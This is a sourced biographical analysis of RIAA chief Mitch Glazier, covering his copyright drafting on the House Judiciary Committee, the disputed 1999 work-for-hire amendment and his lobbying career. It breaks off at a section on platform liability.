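# Mitch Glazier, from House copyright counsel to head of the RIAA

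## Legal training and copyright work for the House Judiciary Committee

Mitch Glazier is an American lawyer and lobbyist who is chairman and chief executive of the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the trade association of US record labels. He joined its staff in 2000 and became its head in January 2019. The RIAA (2026) still gave him both titles on 1 September, in its release on half-year sales, and had announced no successor by early December. Before he lobbied on copyright law, he helped write it during about five years in the 1990s working for the House Judiciary Committee, which handles copyright bills.

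The RIAA represents the companies that make and sell recorded music, including the three major labels, Universal Music, Sony Music and Warner Music. It lobbies Congress, runs campaigns against piracy, certifies gold and platinum records and publishes the industry's revenue figures. For the first half of 2026, it reported US revenue of $6 billion, 82% of it from streaming.

The RIAA's members deal in copyrights on sound recordings. A recorded song normally carries two copyrights. One covers the composition, meaning the melody and words, and usually belongs to the songwriter or a music publisher. The other covers the sound recording, a single fixed performance of that composition, and usually belongs to the label. A singer who records a new version of an old song creates a new recording copyright but leaves the songwriter's unchanged. US federal law has protected compositions since 1831 but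 recordings only since 1972, and the 1972 protection left out radio play. A station that plays a record pays the songwriter and publisher but owes the performer and label nothing. Labels have wanted to close this gap ever since, and the earliest statute in Glazier's biographies closed part of it.

### From Chicago to the committee staff

Glazier's early career, as he has described it, did not involve copyright. He earned a degree in social policy from Northwestern University in 1987. While a student there, he interned for Frank McGarr, a federal judge in Chicago, who suggested Vanderbilt for law school. After graduating from Vanderbilt in 1991, he returned to the federal court in Chicago to clerk for Judge Wayne Andersen for two years, then spent two years as a commercial litigator at the Chicago firm Neal, Gerber & Eisenberg. Most of these details come from *For the Record*, an alumni profile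 by Glenn Peoples that Vanderbilt published shortly before Glazier became chief executive. The profile is friendly throughout and draws largely on an interview with him.

In November 1994 the Republicans won the House, and Henry Hyde, who represented the part of Chicago where Glazier grew up, became chairman of the Judiciary Committee. Glazier had volunteered in Hyde's district office. Hyde offered him a job, and Glazier left the firm and moved to Washington, "scared to death", as he told Peoples.

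A committee counsel is a lawyer hired by the committee's majority or minority party. Counsel have no vote, but they draft bills, line up witnesses, meet with lobbyists and settle wording with the staff of other offices. A member who votes on the result may know only what an aide has told him. Few members may have known about one amendment Glazier worked on. At a May 2000 hearing on a disputed 1999 amendment about who owns sound recordings, Howard Berman, a California Democrat, described a separate problem that celebrities had brought to him the year before. Strangers had registered the celebrities' names as internet addresses and wanted money to give them up. Berman took the problem to "Chairman Coble and Mitch Glazier", and together with a few other members they fixed it with an amendment on the House floor. He doubted that five members of Congress knew what was happening. His account is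 in the House Judiciary Committee's hearing record, *United States Copyright Office and Sound Recordings as Work Made for Hire* (2000).

Copyright also let a counsel work with both parties. Glazier told Peoples that it was the committee's one "completely bipartisan" area, where disagreements depended on members' constituents rather than their politics. In 1997, Barney Frank, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, called the issues "wholly non-partisan".

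Accounts of Glazier's House career give him several titles, but the firmest evidence comes from the House Judiciary Committee's own records. The committee listed him as chief counsel at a September 1997 hearing of its Subcommittee on Courts and Intellectual Property. The staff list printed with a July 1998 hearing, in the committee's *United States Copyright Office* (1999), also names him as the subcommittee's chief counsel. He may well have got the title at the start of 1997, when Howard Coble, a North Carolina Republican, became the subcommittee's chairman. Blaine Merritt, previously a counsel under Glazier, held the post by 25 May 2000.

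Peoples calls Glazier "special counsel and copyright counsel" to Hyde and gives no dates. That most likely describes his first job, from 1995, before he ran the subcommittee's staff. In 2000 Berman called him Coble's "former chief of staff", which seems imprecise. Berman had just set aside his written statement and said he would "ramble for a little while", and the only chief of staff on the committee's lists was Thomas Mooney, who served the full committee. Unless Glazier also ran Coble's personal office, and nothing else suggests he did, Berman meant that he had been chief counsel.

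### A performance right for digital music

The Digital Performance Right in Sound Recordings Act of 1995 gave the owners of recordings a right over public performance for the first time, but only for digital audio transmissions. Congress exempted ordinary broadcast radio, so owners still had no such right over the stations that mattered most in 1995.

The Act's rules for other services depended on how much the listener could choose. A subscription service that played music like a radio channel could use any recording without the owner's permission if it paid a rate fixed under the statute. A service that let the listener pick the song had to get the owner's permission and agree a price. Congress allotted half of the money from the statutory licence to the owner of the recording, 45% to the featured artist and 5% to backing musicians and singers.

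Very few people streamed music in 1995, but the rule for on-demand services turned out to be the valuable one, because a company cannot offer songs on request without the labels' consent. To that extent, C-IP2's short biography, *Mitch Glazier*, fairly credits him with helping to draft and pass laws, including this Act, that "paved the way for the streaming economy". C-IP2 is an intellectual property centre at George Mason University, and Glazier sits on its advisory board.

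Glazier's role in the Act is harder to establish. The biography calls him the committee's "senior" intellectual property counsel, but that description fits 1998 much better than 1995, when he was four years out of law school and new to Washington. Peoples, writing from Glazier's recollections, does not connect him with the Act. The evidence supports only the possibility that he worked on it as a junior member of the staff.

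### Piracy without profit

Congress passed the No Electronic Theft Act of 1997 in response to a failed prosecution. In 1994 federal prosecutors charged David LaMacchia, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with wire fraud over an electronic bulletin board where users uploaded commercial software and others downloaded it free. They used a wire fraud statute because criminal copyright law then covered only infringement for commercial advantage or private financial gain, and LaMacchia made no money from the bulletin board. The court dismissed the case.

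Bob Goodlatte, a Virginia Republican, wrote the bill to close that gap. At the hearing on 11 September 1997, he compared the situation to a man who copies popular films onto hundreds of blank tapes and hands them out on street corners. His bill widened "financial gain" to cover receiving anything of value, including other copyrighted works, so that swapping copies was treated like selling them. It also made large-scale wilful copying a crime even if the copier gained nothing. Goodlatte said at the hearing that the felony threshold was ten or more works worth at least $5,000 in total within 180 days. Congress lowered the figures before passing the bill that November.

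The House Judiciary Committee's record of the hearing, *Copyright Piracy, and H.R. 2265, the No Electronic Theft (NET) Act* (1997), lists "Mitch Glazer, chief counsel" first among the staff present. As chief counsel, Glazier ran the staff work on the subcommittee's bills, so he probably worked on this one. But the bill was Goodlatte's idea and he sponsored it, and the attendance list doesn't show who wrote which clause.

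### Twenty more years of copyright

The Copyright Term Extension Act of 1998 added twenty years to copyright terms. The term for an individual's work went from the author's life plus 50 years to life plus 70. The term for a work made for hire, whose legal author is the employer or commissioning party, went from 75 years after publication to 95. Congress also applied the longer terms to existing works that were still under copyright. This was the most contested part of the law, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 2003. Only state law protected recordings from before 1972, and the act moved the date on which that protection would lapse from 2047 to 2067.

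Glazier's part is less visible in the copyright term extension than in the other three statutes, and the case for his involvement is an inference from his post. Biographical sketches often include the extension among the laws he helped to draft, but work on it began before he became chief counsel of the subcommittee responsible. The House Judiciary Committee (1995) held two days of hearings on it in June and July 1995, under Coble's predecessor Carlos Moorhead. The witnesses included the songwriter Quincy Jones, the film industry's lobbyist Jack Valenti, and the law professor Dennis Karjala, who campaigned against it. Glazier was chief counsel by the time the House took up its bill on 25 March 1998, according to the Congressional Record (1998). In 2000 Coble counted the extension among his subcommittee's achievements "at the behest of artists".

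### The Digital Millennium Copyright Act

The largest of the four, and the one Glazier himself talks about, is the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998. It began as two bills. One would let the United States join two treaties concluded in Geneva in December 1996 under the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency. The other would limit the liability of online services for what their users did. *Statement of Marybeth Peters* (Peters, 1997), the testimony that the head of the US Copyright Office gave to the subcommittee on 16 September 1997, covers both bills.

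Congress merged the bills. Coble presented the final text to the House in October 1998 and described its main parts in the debate printed in the Congressional Record as *Digital Millennium Copyright Act* (1998). The act made it illegal to break the technical locks that owners put on digital works, or to remove the information that identifies a work and its owner. It set rules for when online services were liable. It also extended the 1995 system by creating a statutory licence for companies that broadcast music over the internet, and it allowed repair firms to switch on a customer's computer without infringing the copyright in its software.

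The rules on liability took longest to settle. Telephone companies and internet providers feared lawsuits over material they had never seen, while copyright owners feared that nobody would be held responsible for it. Goodlatte had failed to broker a deal in the previous Congress, but he tried again in 1997 at Coble's request and succeeded. Frank said the hard part was protecting property rights without giving the services an "excessive incentive to censor".

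The compromise is known as notice and takedown. To qualify, a service that stores material for its users must register an agent to receive complaints and adopt a policy of cutting off repeat infringers. It has no duty to search for infringement. A copyright owner who finds an unauthorized copy sends the agent a written notice identifying the work and the copy's location. The owner must declare a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorized and swear that they have authority to act. The service must then promptly remove the copy or block access to it, and tell the user who posted it.

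A user who thinks the removal was a mistake can send a counter-notice, under penalty of perjury, and must accept the jurisdiction of a federal court. The service forwards it to the complainant and restores the material after ten to fourteen business days, unless the complainant has sued. A service that follows these steps owes no damages for what its user did. It loses that protection if it learns of an infringement in some other way and leaves the copy up, or if it profits directly from infringement it can control.

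Peoples writes that Glazier "helped craft" the Act, a modest claim with decent support. Goodlatte, in remarks he put into the Congressional Record (1998) on 12 February, said that his own staff, Coble's and Frank's had tried to combine suggestions from the two sides into a second draft on liability that both could accept. Glazier was Coble's chief counsel on the subcommittee in those months, so he was very probably among the staff who did this work.

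He was not the Act's architect, though. Goodlatte ran the negotiations on liability, and the House Commerce Committee, which competed with the Judiciary Committee for control of the bill, rewrote much of the part on technical locks. Scott Klug, a Wisconsin Republican on the Commerce Committee, told the House that the Judiciary Committee's original wording had threatened the Supreme Court's 1984 ruling in favour of the home video recorder. He said his side had secured wider room for fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without permission. Klug thanked three aides by name. Nobody in the debate mentioned Glazier, but that is weak evidence about his role, since Coble and Hyde's other colleagues thanked only members.

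Glazier later told Peoples that less than two years after Congress passed the Act, notice and takedown had been "rendered useless by a new technology that nobody could foresee coming". He meant Napster, the file-sharing service that appeared in June 1999 and that the RIAA soon fought in court. He was right up to a point. Notice and takedown depends on a company being able to delete a copy from its server. Napster's servers held only an index, and the songs passed directly between users' computers, so removing one entry left the same recording on thousands of other machines.

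The subcommittee spent a morning in 1997, with Glazier present, on people who gave away copyrighted works for nothing, so "nobody could foresee" is only half right. Its members had not pictured a way to do this without a central store of copies. "Useless" is too strong for any service that does store its users' files, and Peoples himself credits the same rules with helping to create and sustain YouTube.

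## The 1999 amendment on ownership of sound recordings

Glazier's critics have said more about a four-word amendment than about those four statutes. In November 1999, while he was still the subcommittee's chief counsel, Congress added "as a sound recording" to a definition in the Copyright Act. Many recording artists concluded that the change had permanently given their recordings to the labels. Glazier was working for the labels' trade association within six months of the amendment, and Congress removed the words within a year.

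### Who counts as the author

Copyright belongs first to a work's author, normally the person who made it, but for a work made for hire, the author is the employer or commissioning party. A work can qualify because an employee created it as part of the job. Calling someone an employee in a contract does not settle whether they are one. Since a 1989 Supreme Court ruling, courts have looked at the working relationship itself, including who supplies the tools, who hires the assistants and how the worker is paid.

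The other route is for work commissioned from outsiders, and it is narrower. Both sides must agree in writing that the work is made for hire, and the work must also fall into one of nine categories:

- a contribution to a collective work, such as a magazine or encyclopedia
- part of a film or other audiovisual work
- a translation
- a supplementary work, such as a foreword or index
- a compilation
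- an instructional text
- a test
- answer material for a test
- an atlas

If a commissioned work fits none of these, the written agreement cannot make it a work made for hire.

Sound recordings were not on the list. In *Sound Recordings as Works Made for Hire*, her written statement to the House as head of the Copyright Office, Peters (2000) traced the omission to the 1960s, when each industry argued for its own category. Nobody proposed recordings, which had no federal copyright yet. Labels at the time owned the studios, employed the backing singers and regarded featured artists as employees too, so they may have seen no need for a category. By 1999 many artists were hiring their own producers, musicians and studios, and it had become much harder to describe them as employees.

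Authorship matters so much because of the termination right. An author who has transferred a copyright can end the transfer after 35 years and take the copyright back, whatever the contract says. Congress created the right because authors often sell when they are unknown and nobody can tell what the work will be worth. The author must end the transfer within a five-year window and give between two and ten years' notice. The right does not apply to works made for hire.

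Suppose a label commissions an album under a contract signed in 2000 and releases it that year. If the singer counts as the author, she can send notice from 2025 and reclaim the US copyright from 2035. If she has not reclaimed it by 2040, the label keeps it for the rest of the term. If the label counts as the author, she cannot reclaim the copyright, which lasts for 95 years after release, to the end of 2095. The label could then collect up to sixty more years of income from the album.

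For most albums that income would be negligible. Hilary Rosen, then president of the RIAA, told Congress that of 38,857 albums released in 1999, only 233 had sold more than 250,000 copies. The termination right matters for the few recordings that still sell after 35 years, which are the ones a label least wants to lose.

### How the words entered a satellite television bill

The official reason for the amendment came from the cybersquatting bill and was unrelated to termination. Berman and Glazier had amended that bill to protect celebrities' names as internet addresses. After the Senate changed the wording, the negotiators needed a way for companies to keep using an artist's name legitimately, for instance to promote a record. Rosen gave the RIAA's version in a January 2000 letter to the trade magazine *Billboard*, and the letter is in the House Judiciary Committee's hearing record. She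 wrote that after someone proposed an exception for names used in works made for hire, congressional staff decided to confirm in the Copyright Act that sound recordings were eligible for that status.

This is coherent, but it doesn't explain why the amendment was so broad. The negotiators could have named sound recordings in the cybersquatting exception and left the Copyright Act alone. Instead they changed the definition of work made for hire for every purpose, including termination. *Four little words*, a 2000 Salon article published after the two sides had agreed on repeal, reported that Congress later widened the cybersquatting language, so the amendment was not needed even for its stated purpose. Peters also recalled being asked about computer programs at the same time as sound recordings. Software has no obvious connection with celebrities' names, which suggests that somebody was thinking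 about work made for hire more generally.

By then the cybersquatting provisions were part of a satellite television bill in conference, where House and Senate negotiators agree on a single text. That text went into a 1,740-page spending bill, with the four words under the heading "Technical Amendments".

Margaret Cone, a lobbyist who often represented artists, had a tip that a bill contained such a provision. She told Salon that she searched one copyright bill and part of the satellite bill without success before finding it "on a fluke" among the definitions on 16 November. She hurried to the subcommittee's offices to protest, but to no effect. On 18 November Jack Golodner of the AFL-CIO, the trade union federation, rang Berman with the same complaint and faxed him a law firm's letter about it. The House passed the bill half an hour after the fax arrived.

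Berman recalled that the Senate passed it the same night, but Rosen's letter implies a slightly later vote. She wrote that the RIAA had announced the change in a press release on 19 November, before final passage, and offered this as proof that nobody had sneaked anything through. The House had already voted by then, so the press release came too late for most objectors to act. President Clinton signed the bill on 29 November.

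### Who put them there

Salon reported that Glazier inserted the words at the RIAA's request, consulted only a handful of congressional aides, and succeeded because he described the change as technical and uncontroversial. No member of Congress had sponsored it. Michael Greene, head of the Recording Academy, which awards the Grammys, also called Glazier the amendment's author in his written statement for the hearing on 25 May 2000.

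Coble opened that hearing with a different account. He said two staffers, whom he did not name, had raised the subject in front of the whole conference staff several days before the negotiations ended. By his account, every aide could have taken it to his or her member, and nobody objected. He said staff had also consulted Peters, the Register of Copyrights.

Peters confirmed that she had received a call and had said the change seemed to reflect existing practice. But she had also expressed concerns and "recommended against putting it in without a full hearing", which Coble had left out. The consultation was weak because her main advice was ignored.

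The House Judiciary Committee's record, however, supports Coble on who knew about the proposal. Berman said that he and his Senate counterparts had been aware of it. Goodlatte, one of the House negotiators, said he had been "actively involved in the deliberations" and had supported the wording. So Glazier can't have slipped it past every member of Congress. Those who knew of it probably didn't understand what it would do. Berman admitted he had thought it technical partly because he had confused a collective work, which is assembled from separate works, with one that several people make together.

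It is less clear whether the RIAA asked for the amendment, since Coble did not say where the two staffers got the idea. When Coble asked Rosen why the amendment had been necessary, she said, "We didn't seek this change because we thought it was necessary," which does not rule out that the RIAA sought it. John Conyers, the full committee's senior Democrat, then asked whether the association had ever sought the change from artists or Congress, and she answered, "No, sir."

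In July, *Billboard* cast doubt on that answer. According to Salon, the magazine reported that the RIAA's general counsel had written to the Register in 1990, hoping to have sound recordings added to an earlier bill on work made for hire. His successor, Cary Sherman, said the association had "later learned of discussions we hadn't been aware of before". Although the letter went to the Copyright Office rather than Congress, and Rosen may not have known about it, it shows that the labels had wanted the change long before anyone worried about cybersquatting. Salon named no source for its statement that the RIAA asked Glazier directly, but a request from the RIAA is the most likely explanation for the amendment.

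Berman went furthest in defending the people involved, saying he knew that "no conspiracy or quid pro quo" lay behind the amendment. His denial carries some weight because he had followed the negotiations himself, but he was not neutral, because his own office had let the amendment through. He also accepted that the change was not technical, arguing that Congress changes the law when it adopts one side's reading of a disputed point. Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, said Glazier had been "maligned" and called him honourable and decent. She had not been on the conference committee, so she could not vouch for what happened there.

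Rick Boucher, a Virginia Democrat, said at the hearing that the loss of artists' rights "may well have been inadvertent" and declined to suggest that anyone had acted in the dark of night. In August he told the *Austin Chronicle* that a staffer had added the amendment "in the dark of night". *Billboard*'s report on the 1990 letter came out between the two remarks and may have changed his mind. But he gave no first-hand account of the negotiations at the hearing, so his later claim is weak evidence against Glazier.

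### Whether the law had changed

The RIAA argued that the amendment had changed almost nothing in the law. Paul Goldstein, a Stanford law professor who testified on its behalf, said that an album is a collective work and each track a contribution to it. By his reasoning, recordings made for albums had qualified as works made for hire since 1978, provided the contract said so. This held even when all the tracks came from one artist, because a 1976 House report had counted collections of a single author's writings as collective works.

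Sheryl Crow, who testified for a group of artists, said the songs on her albums were more like chapters. Her lawyer, Jay Cooper, added that a book is not a collective work just because it has chapters. Goldstein replied, more convincingly, that a chapter of a thriller rarely stands alone, whereas a track does.

But his argument did not cover songs released on their own. Peters pointed out that listeners might soon download single tracks instead of buying albums, and a recording made to be released by itself is not a contribution to anything. The amendment would make such a recording eligible too. Under questioning, Goldstein conceded that the amendment had "substantive consequence, no question about that", though he thought the consequence was small.

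The labels also had a practical argument, which Peters took seriously. A recording may have a dozen possible authors, including the producer and session musicians. If five band members sign one contract, three must agree to terminate it. But a producer who signed separately could terminate alone and license the same recording to a rival company. The first label would lose its exclusive rights and much of its reason to keep selling the record. Rosen warned that a disgruntled former band member might license a song for a toilet cleaner advertisement.

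Greene dismissed this as "confetti". He said session players and engineers already sign agreements giving up any claim to authorship. Crow also argued that she was in charge of her recordings. She said she wrote most of her material, chose the musicians and repaid the recording costs out of her royalties, whereas a film studio pays for its own productions. Peters sought a compromise. She saw "much merit" in the amendment but wanted to keep the termination right for the main contributors, such as featured singers and perhaps some producers, though she admitted she had no wording for this.

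The artists' contracts complicated both sides' arguments. Nearly all of them already described the recordings as works made for hire. Cooper had failed to get the clause removed for Crow, even after she became successful. He had let clients sign anyway because he believed the clause had no effect while recordings were missing from the list. Every contract also included a fallback under which the artist transferred the copyright if the work turned out not to be made for hire, and a transfer can be terminated after 35 years. The amendment could give legal force to the work-for-hire clause, which artists' lawyers had treated as having none.

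Peters said the amendment applied only from 29 November 1999. Robert Wexler, a Florida Democrat, asked why anyone was outraged, then, since artists signing new contracts would know the terms and could bargain over them. Berman replied that artists with too little power to strike out the clause are also the most likely to need a second chance 35 years later. Congress had given the same reason for creating the right. Wexler agreed, but added that unknown artists also gain the most from a label's help.

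### When Glazier joined the RIAA

Greene said in a statement for the hearing of 25 May 2000 that the RIAA had "later hired" Glazier, and Merritt was chief counsel by then. Glazier joined the association in 2000, so he must have started between January and late May, less than six months after Clinton signed the bill.

Neither Greene nor Salon says when Glazier and the RIAA first discussed a job, and that date matters more than the date he started there. If they were talking before mid-November, he was handling an amendment that a prospective employer wanted. If the RIAA approached him in the new year, the move looks bad but isn't evidence of his motives when the amendment was added. Berman's denial of a quid pro quo doesn't help much, because he gave no dates either.

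Glazier did not testify in May, and Salon did not quote him. The closest thing to a comment from him in the hearing record is from Greene, an opponent, who wrote that Glazier had "repeatedly remarked" that the amendment only clarified a long-standing industry practice. Coble first reacted to the complaints the same way, and the RIAA held that position throughout.

### The repeal and the claims since

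William Delahunt, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked Rosen whether the industry would mind a repeal if the amendment had been unnecessary. She said that a flat repeal would be "extremely prejudicial". Her worry was reasonable, because a court might read the deletion as a decision by Congress that recordings could never be works made for hire. That would leave the labels worse off than before 1999. Artists had the opposite fear, that a court would see the word "technical" and conclude that recordings had always qualified.

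Meanwhile, Crow and Don Henley of the Eagles were leading the Artists' Coalition, a group of 46 musicians and managers that soon renamed itself the Recording Artists' Coalition. The RIAA was suing Napster in the name of copyright, and Henley pointed out in *Billboard* that it had also taken away artists' copyrights. Cooper told Salon that the labels needed artists on their side against Napster. In early August 2000 the RIAA agreed to ask Congress to repeal the amendment.

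Clinton signed the bill on 27 October. Jeweler (2001), in *The "Work Made for Hire and Copyright Corrections Act of 2000"*, a report for Congress's research service, explains that Congress deleted the four words with effect from the day they had become law. Congress also ordered courts and the Copyright Office to give no legal significance to the addition or the deletion, and to read the definition as if neither had happened. Berman had asked for roughly this in May. As Jeweler observed, the underlying question was still unsettled. Artists and labels could again argue over whether artists had a termination right, as they had before the amendment.

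It remained so in early 2026. The first terminations under the 35-year rule became possible in 2013, and in 2026 the five-year window for termination covers transfers made between 1986 and 1991. Universal has resisted many of the termination notices it received. A group of artists led by the singer John Waite sued it in 2019, but in January 2023 a federal judge in New York refused to let them proceed as a class, because each recording could need its own evidence about how it was made. The hip-hop group Salt-N-Pepa sued Universal in 2025. Another New York judge dismissed their case in January 2026, finding that they had never owned the copyrights and so had made no transfer that they could terminate.

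Neither ruling decided whether an ordinary album track is a contribution to a collective work, and no appeals court had by then. Artists who signed in 2000 have been able to send notices since 2025. The earliest recordings that the 1999 amendment would have covered reach their 35th year at the end of 2034.

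## Lobbying for the record labels and the rise to chief executive

Glazier joined the RIAA in 2000 as senior vice president of government relations, a move his critics tied to the 1999 amendment. He later became executive vice president for public policy and industry relations. That job covered state and federal copyright law, free speech issues, relations with artists, and policy dealings with entertainment and technology groups, according to Radio World's *Executive Changes at Top for RIAA*.

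In August 2011 the RIAA's chief, Mitch Bainwol, left to run a carmakers' association. The board replaced him with Cary Sherman, who had joined as general counsel in 1997. The RIAA also promoted Glazier to senior executive vice president. The Associated Press (2011) reported that Glazier had handled government relations for eleven years by then. He kept that work and took on additional duties.

On 3 April 2017 the association made Glazier president and announced that he would succeed Sherman. He became chairman and chief executive on 1 January 2019. Michele Ballantyne, a former Clinton White House lawyer who had also lobbied for the RIAA, became chief operating officer.

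### Who the chief executive speaks for

The RIAA's board chooses its chief and oversees its industry-wide work. In late 2026, the RIAA's *Board & Executives* listed 27 directors, including Glazier and Ballantyne. Universal, Sony and Warner had six each, counting the labels they own, and the other seven came from companies such as Disney, Concord and Sub Pop. If each director has one vote, any two of the three largest companies are two votes short of a majority, and all three together have enough to win any majority vote.

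The announcement of Glazier's promotion, RIAA (2017), carried praise from the general counsels of the three major labels, Universal, Warner and Sony. Bob Goodlatte and John Conyers, their parties' leaders on the House Judiciary Committee, endorsed him in a joint statement. Both had questioned the RIAA's witnesses in 2000.

Glazier often talks about the "music community", but his employers are record companies. When he took over the RIAA, the Recording Academy pointed out that it represents all music creators, while the RIAA represents the major labels. Glazier can fairly claim to speak for both labels and performers on piracy and radio royalties, where they want the same thing, but they are opponents on termination rights.

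He has also continued to lobby. The RIAA's federally required *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June lists him as one of six people who lobbied for the group. It also names Sony Corporation and Universal Music Group N.V., the foreign parents of two RIAA members, as having an interest in the lobbying.

### The campaign against file sharing

Glazier told Peoples that he had expected the RIAA to give him a rest from "contentious issues". Instead he spent more than a decade on piracy, a fight he later compared with the one over generative AI. He said he "loved putting together a campaign" that combined litigation, policy, and communications and education, so that each part helped the others. A court victory, for instance, gives a lobbyist something to bargain with when asking a company for a voluntary agreement.

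He added that the association did this "with very few resources". It spent between $2.4 million and $6.5 million a year on federal lobbying from 2001 to 2020, which is modest for an industry with revenue in the billions. But those figures exclude the lawsuits, which the labels could pay for separately.

The labels had sued Napster in December 1999, before he arrived. In February 2001 an appeals court held that Napster was probably liable, because it knew of infringing files and could remove them from its index. Napster shut down its free service that July. Its successors avoided a central index, and lower courts ruled that one of them, Grokster, was not liable for what people did with its software. Those courts relied on the 1984 ruling that had protected the home video recorder because it had substantial lawful uses.

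In June 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the lower courts. It held that a company that distributes a product and encourages people to infringe with it is liable for their infringement, even if the product also has lawful uses. Grokster had courted former Napster users, made no attempt to filter out infringing files, and earned more advertising revenue as more people used its software. The ruling gave the labels a way to hold file-sharing companies liable without having to ban the technology.

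Glazier handled the policy side of the campaign and probably had a say in how the suits fitted into it, but he didn't run this litigation. Sherman, as president from 2001, coordinated legal and enforcement strategy, and the 2017 announcement lists Grokster among his achievements. Steven Marks, the general counsel, was responsible for the legal and litigation departments, according to the American Law Institute's *Steven M. Marks*.

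### The lawsuits against users

In September 2003 the labels, through the RIAA, began suing people who shared songs from home. Investigators looked for users offering large numbers of files and noted their internet addresses. At first the RIAA used a subpoena procedure in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act to get subscribers' names from internet providers without filing a suit. An appeals court ruled in December 2003 that the procedure did not cover providers that only carry traffic, so the labels had to sue unnamed defendants before asking a judge for their identities.

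Most defendants settled, typically for about $3,000 in the early years. Fighting was risky because a court could award from $750 to $150,000 for each song, whatever the label had lost. Jammie Thomas-Rasset, a Minnesota woman who went to trial over 24 songs, faced a verdict of $1.92 million in 2009, and an appeals court eventually reduced the award to $222,000. The campaign targeted more than 30,000 people before the RIAA announced in late 2008 that it would stop bringing new cases.

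Critics had a strong case against how the labels chose their targets. An internet address identifies an account, and the person paying for the account may not be the one sharing files. The labels sued an 83-year-old woman who had recently died and a family that reportedly had no computer. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and Public Citizen, which defend users' and consumers' rights, objected that people could lose their anonymity before they could contest the order. Because the possible damages were so large, an innocent person could reasonably decide to settle.

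The RIAA's basic legal claim was sound, since uploading songs to strangers infringes copyright. It is harder to say whether the lawsuits worked. File sharing continued and sales kept falling, but nobody knows how far sales would have fallen without them.

Glazier has defended the association's unpopularity more than the suits. If a trade association is any good, he told Peoples, "your job is for people to hate you and not your companies". The remark is candid and accurate, since the labels were the plaintiffs but the public blamed the RIAA. However, it doesn't address the complaints of people who were sued by mistake.

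### Agreements with other companies

Peoples gives Glazier a major role in the quieter work: running education campaigns at colleges, reaching agreements with large internet providers, and getting app stores to remove illegal music apps and payment processors to cut off pirate download sites. This work fits his job of dealing with other industries much better than the lawsuits do. But Peoples relied heavily on Glazier's account, and others shared the work. For example, the RIAA credits Ballantyne with an important part in a 2008 law on illegal downloading at colleges.

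The largest agreement with providers, the Copyright Alert System, dates from July 2011. Five companies, including Comcast, AT&T and Verizon, agreed to pass on warnings to subscribers whose accounts had been used for piracy. Cox Communications, a large cable company, never joined. After repeated warnings, a provider could slow the connection or make the customer read about copyright, but the agreement did not require it to cut anyone off. The parties ended the system in January 2017.

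Payment firms could put a different kind of pressure on pirate sites. A foreign site may be beyond the reach of American courts, but if it charges for downloads, it needs a company to process its customers' card payments.

The RIAA's worst defeat of these years, which Peoples leaves out, was over the Stop Online Piracy Act. The RIAA supported the bill in late 2011. It would have let courts order American companies to stop dealing with foreign pirate sites and, in its original form, order internet providers to block them. Wikipedia and thousands of other sites blacked out their pages in protest on 18 January 2012, and congressional leaders shelved the bill within days. Glazier was leading the RIAA's work on Capitol Hill at the time, so he must bear some responsibility for the defeat, although film companies and many other businesses also lobbied for the bill.

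### From discs to subscriptions

US recorded music revenue was $14.6 billion in 1999, according to the RIAA, and still close to that peak when Glazier arrived in 2000. CDs accounted for about 90% of revenue. The total fell to $10.4 billion by 2007 and about $6.9 billion by 2015, less than half the peak even before adjusting for inflation. Piracy was one cause, and another was that people could now buy a single song for about a dollar instead of the whole album.

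Revenue began growing again in 2016, rising 11.4% to $7.7 billion. In the first half of 2026 it was $6 billion, up 6.9% from a year earlier, with $3.4 billion coming from paid subscriptions. CD revenue rose 58.6% over the same period, but from a very low base. The older totals are retail values, while the $6 billion figure appears to be wholesale, so comparing them directly would understate the recovery.

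None of this is good evidence about Glazier's performance, because recorded music revenue also recovered in countries where the RIAA does not lobby, once services such as Spotify offered something more convenient than piracy. He did not create the demand for subscriptions, though he worked on some of the copyright law that gave the labels a strong position in negotiations with those services.

### The Music Modernization Act

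The Music Modernization Act of 2018 combined three bills. The first dealt with songs rather than recordings. A streaming service needed a licence to reproduce each song, and under the old rules it had to notify the song's owner, or file with the Copyright Office if it couldn't find the owner. Services offered tens of millions of tracks and failed to do this for many of them, which exposed them to enormous damages. One publisher sued Spotify for $1.6 billion.

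Congress replaced this with a single blanket licence, available from January 2021. Services report what they play and pay royalties to a new body, the Mechanical Licensing Collective, which maintains a database of owners and pays them. In return, the act limited what owners who had not sued before 2018 could recover for past infringements.

The labels gained more from the second part, which covered recordings made before 15 February 1972. Federal copyright did not yet protect these recordings, and some digital radio services had argued that they owed nothing for playing them. The act brought the recordings into the federal royalty system and gave owners federal remedies against unauthorized use. Recordings published before 1923 became free to use in 2022, and later ones lose protection in stages, with those from 1957 onwards protected until February 2067. The Internet Archive, a digital library,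 had opposed an earlier version, and the final act lets libraries make non-commercial use of old recordings that are no longer on sale.

The third part let producers and sound engineers collect a share of digital royalties directly. The act also required the judges who set satellite radio's royalty rates to aim for the rates a willing buyer and seller would agree on, which the labels expected to raise Sirius XM's payments.

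Neil Portnow, head of the Recording Academy, had called in 2014 for the industry's factions to lobby together. In January 2018 the RIAA, the music publishers' association and groups of songwriters agreed to support one another's bills, and Goodlatte combined them that April. This worked because nearly everyone gained something: songwriters got a better system for finding and paying them, streaming services escaped ruinous lawsuits, and labels and older performers got money for old records. The package also avoided opposition from broadcasters by leaving out royalties from ordinary radio. When Sherman retired, he still called the lack of those royalties "the most gaping hole in our rights."

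The House passed the package 415 to 0 on 25 April. The unanimous vote shows how thoroughly the interested companies had settled their differences beforehand, but it is little evidence of how closely members had examined the details. In the Senate, however, Sirius XM objected to the terms for older recordings, and the RIAA and the publishers had to negotiate a deal with the company before the bill could pass. President Trump signed it on 11 October.

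Glazier was the RIAA's president throughout the negotiations. When he became chief executive, the association's announcement, RIAA (2019), said he "was credited with finding the common ground" that got the law passed, but did not say by whom. An older version of RIAA's *Board & Executives* says that Morna Willens, now its chief policy officer, led the work on licensing reform in Congress. Ballantyne's biography also claims an "instrumental role" for her. Glazier was very likely among the labels' main negotiators, but several people built the coalition, and Portnow had begun calling for one years earlier.

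### Platform liability and *Cox v. Sony*

When Glazier took office, he said he wanted a music business that worked for everyone from artists to streaming services, and that the RIAA had to "embrace digital music innovations" while protecting what made music great. But he spent much of his first four years on the old question of how far an internet company is responsible for what its users do.

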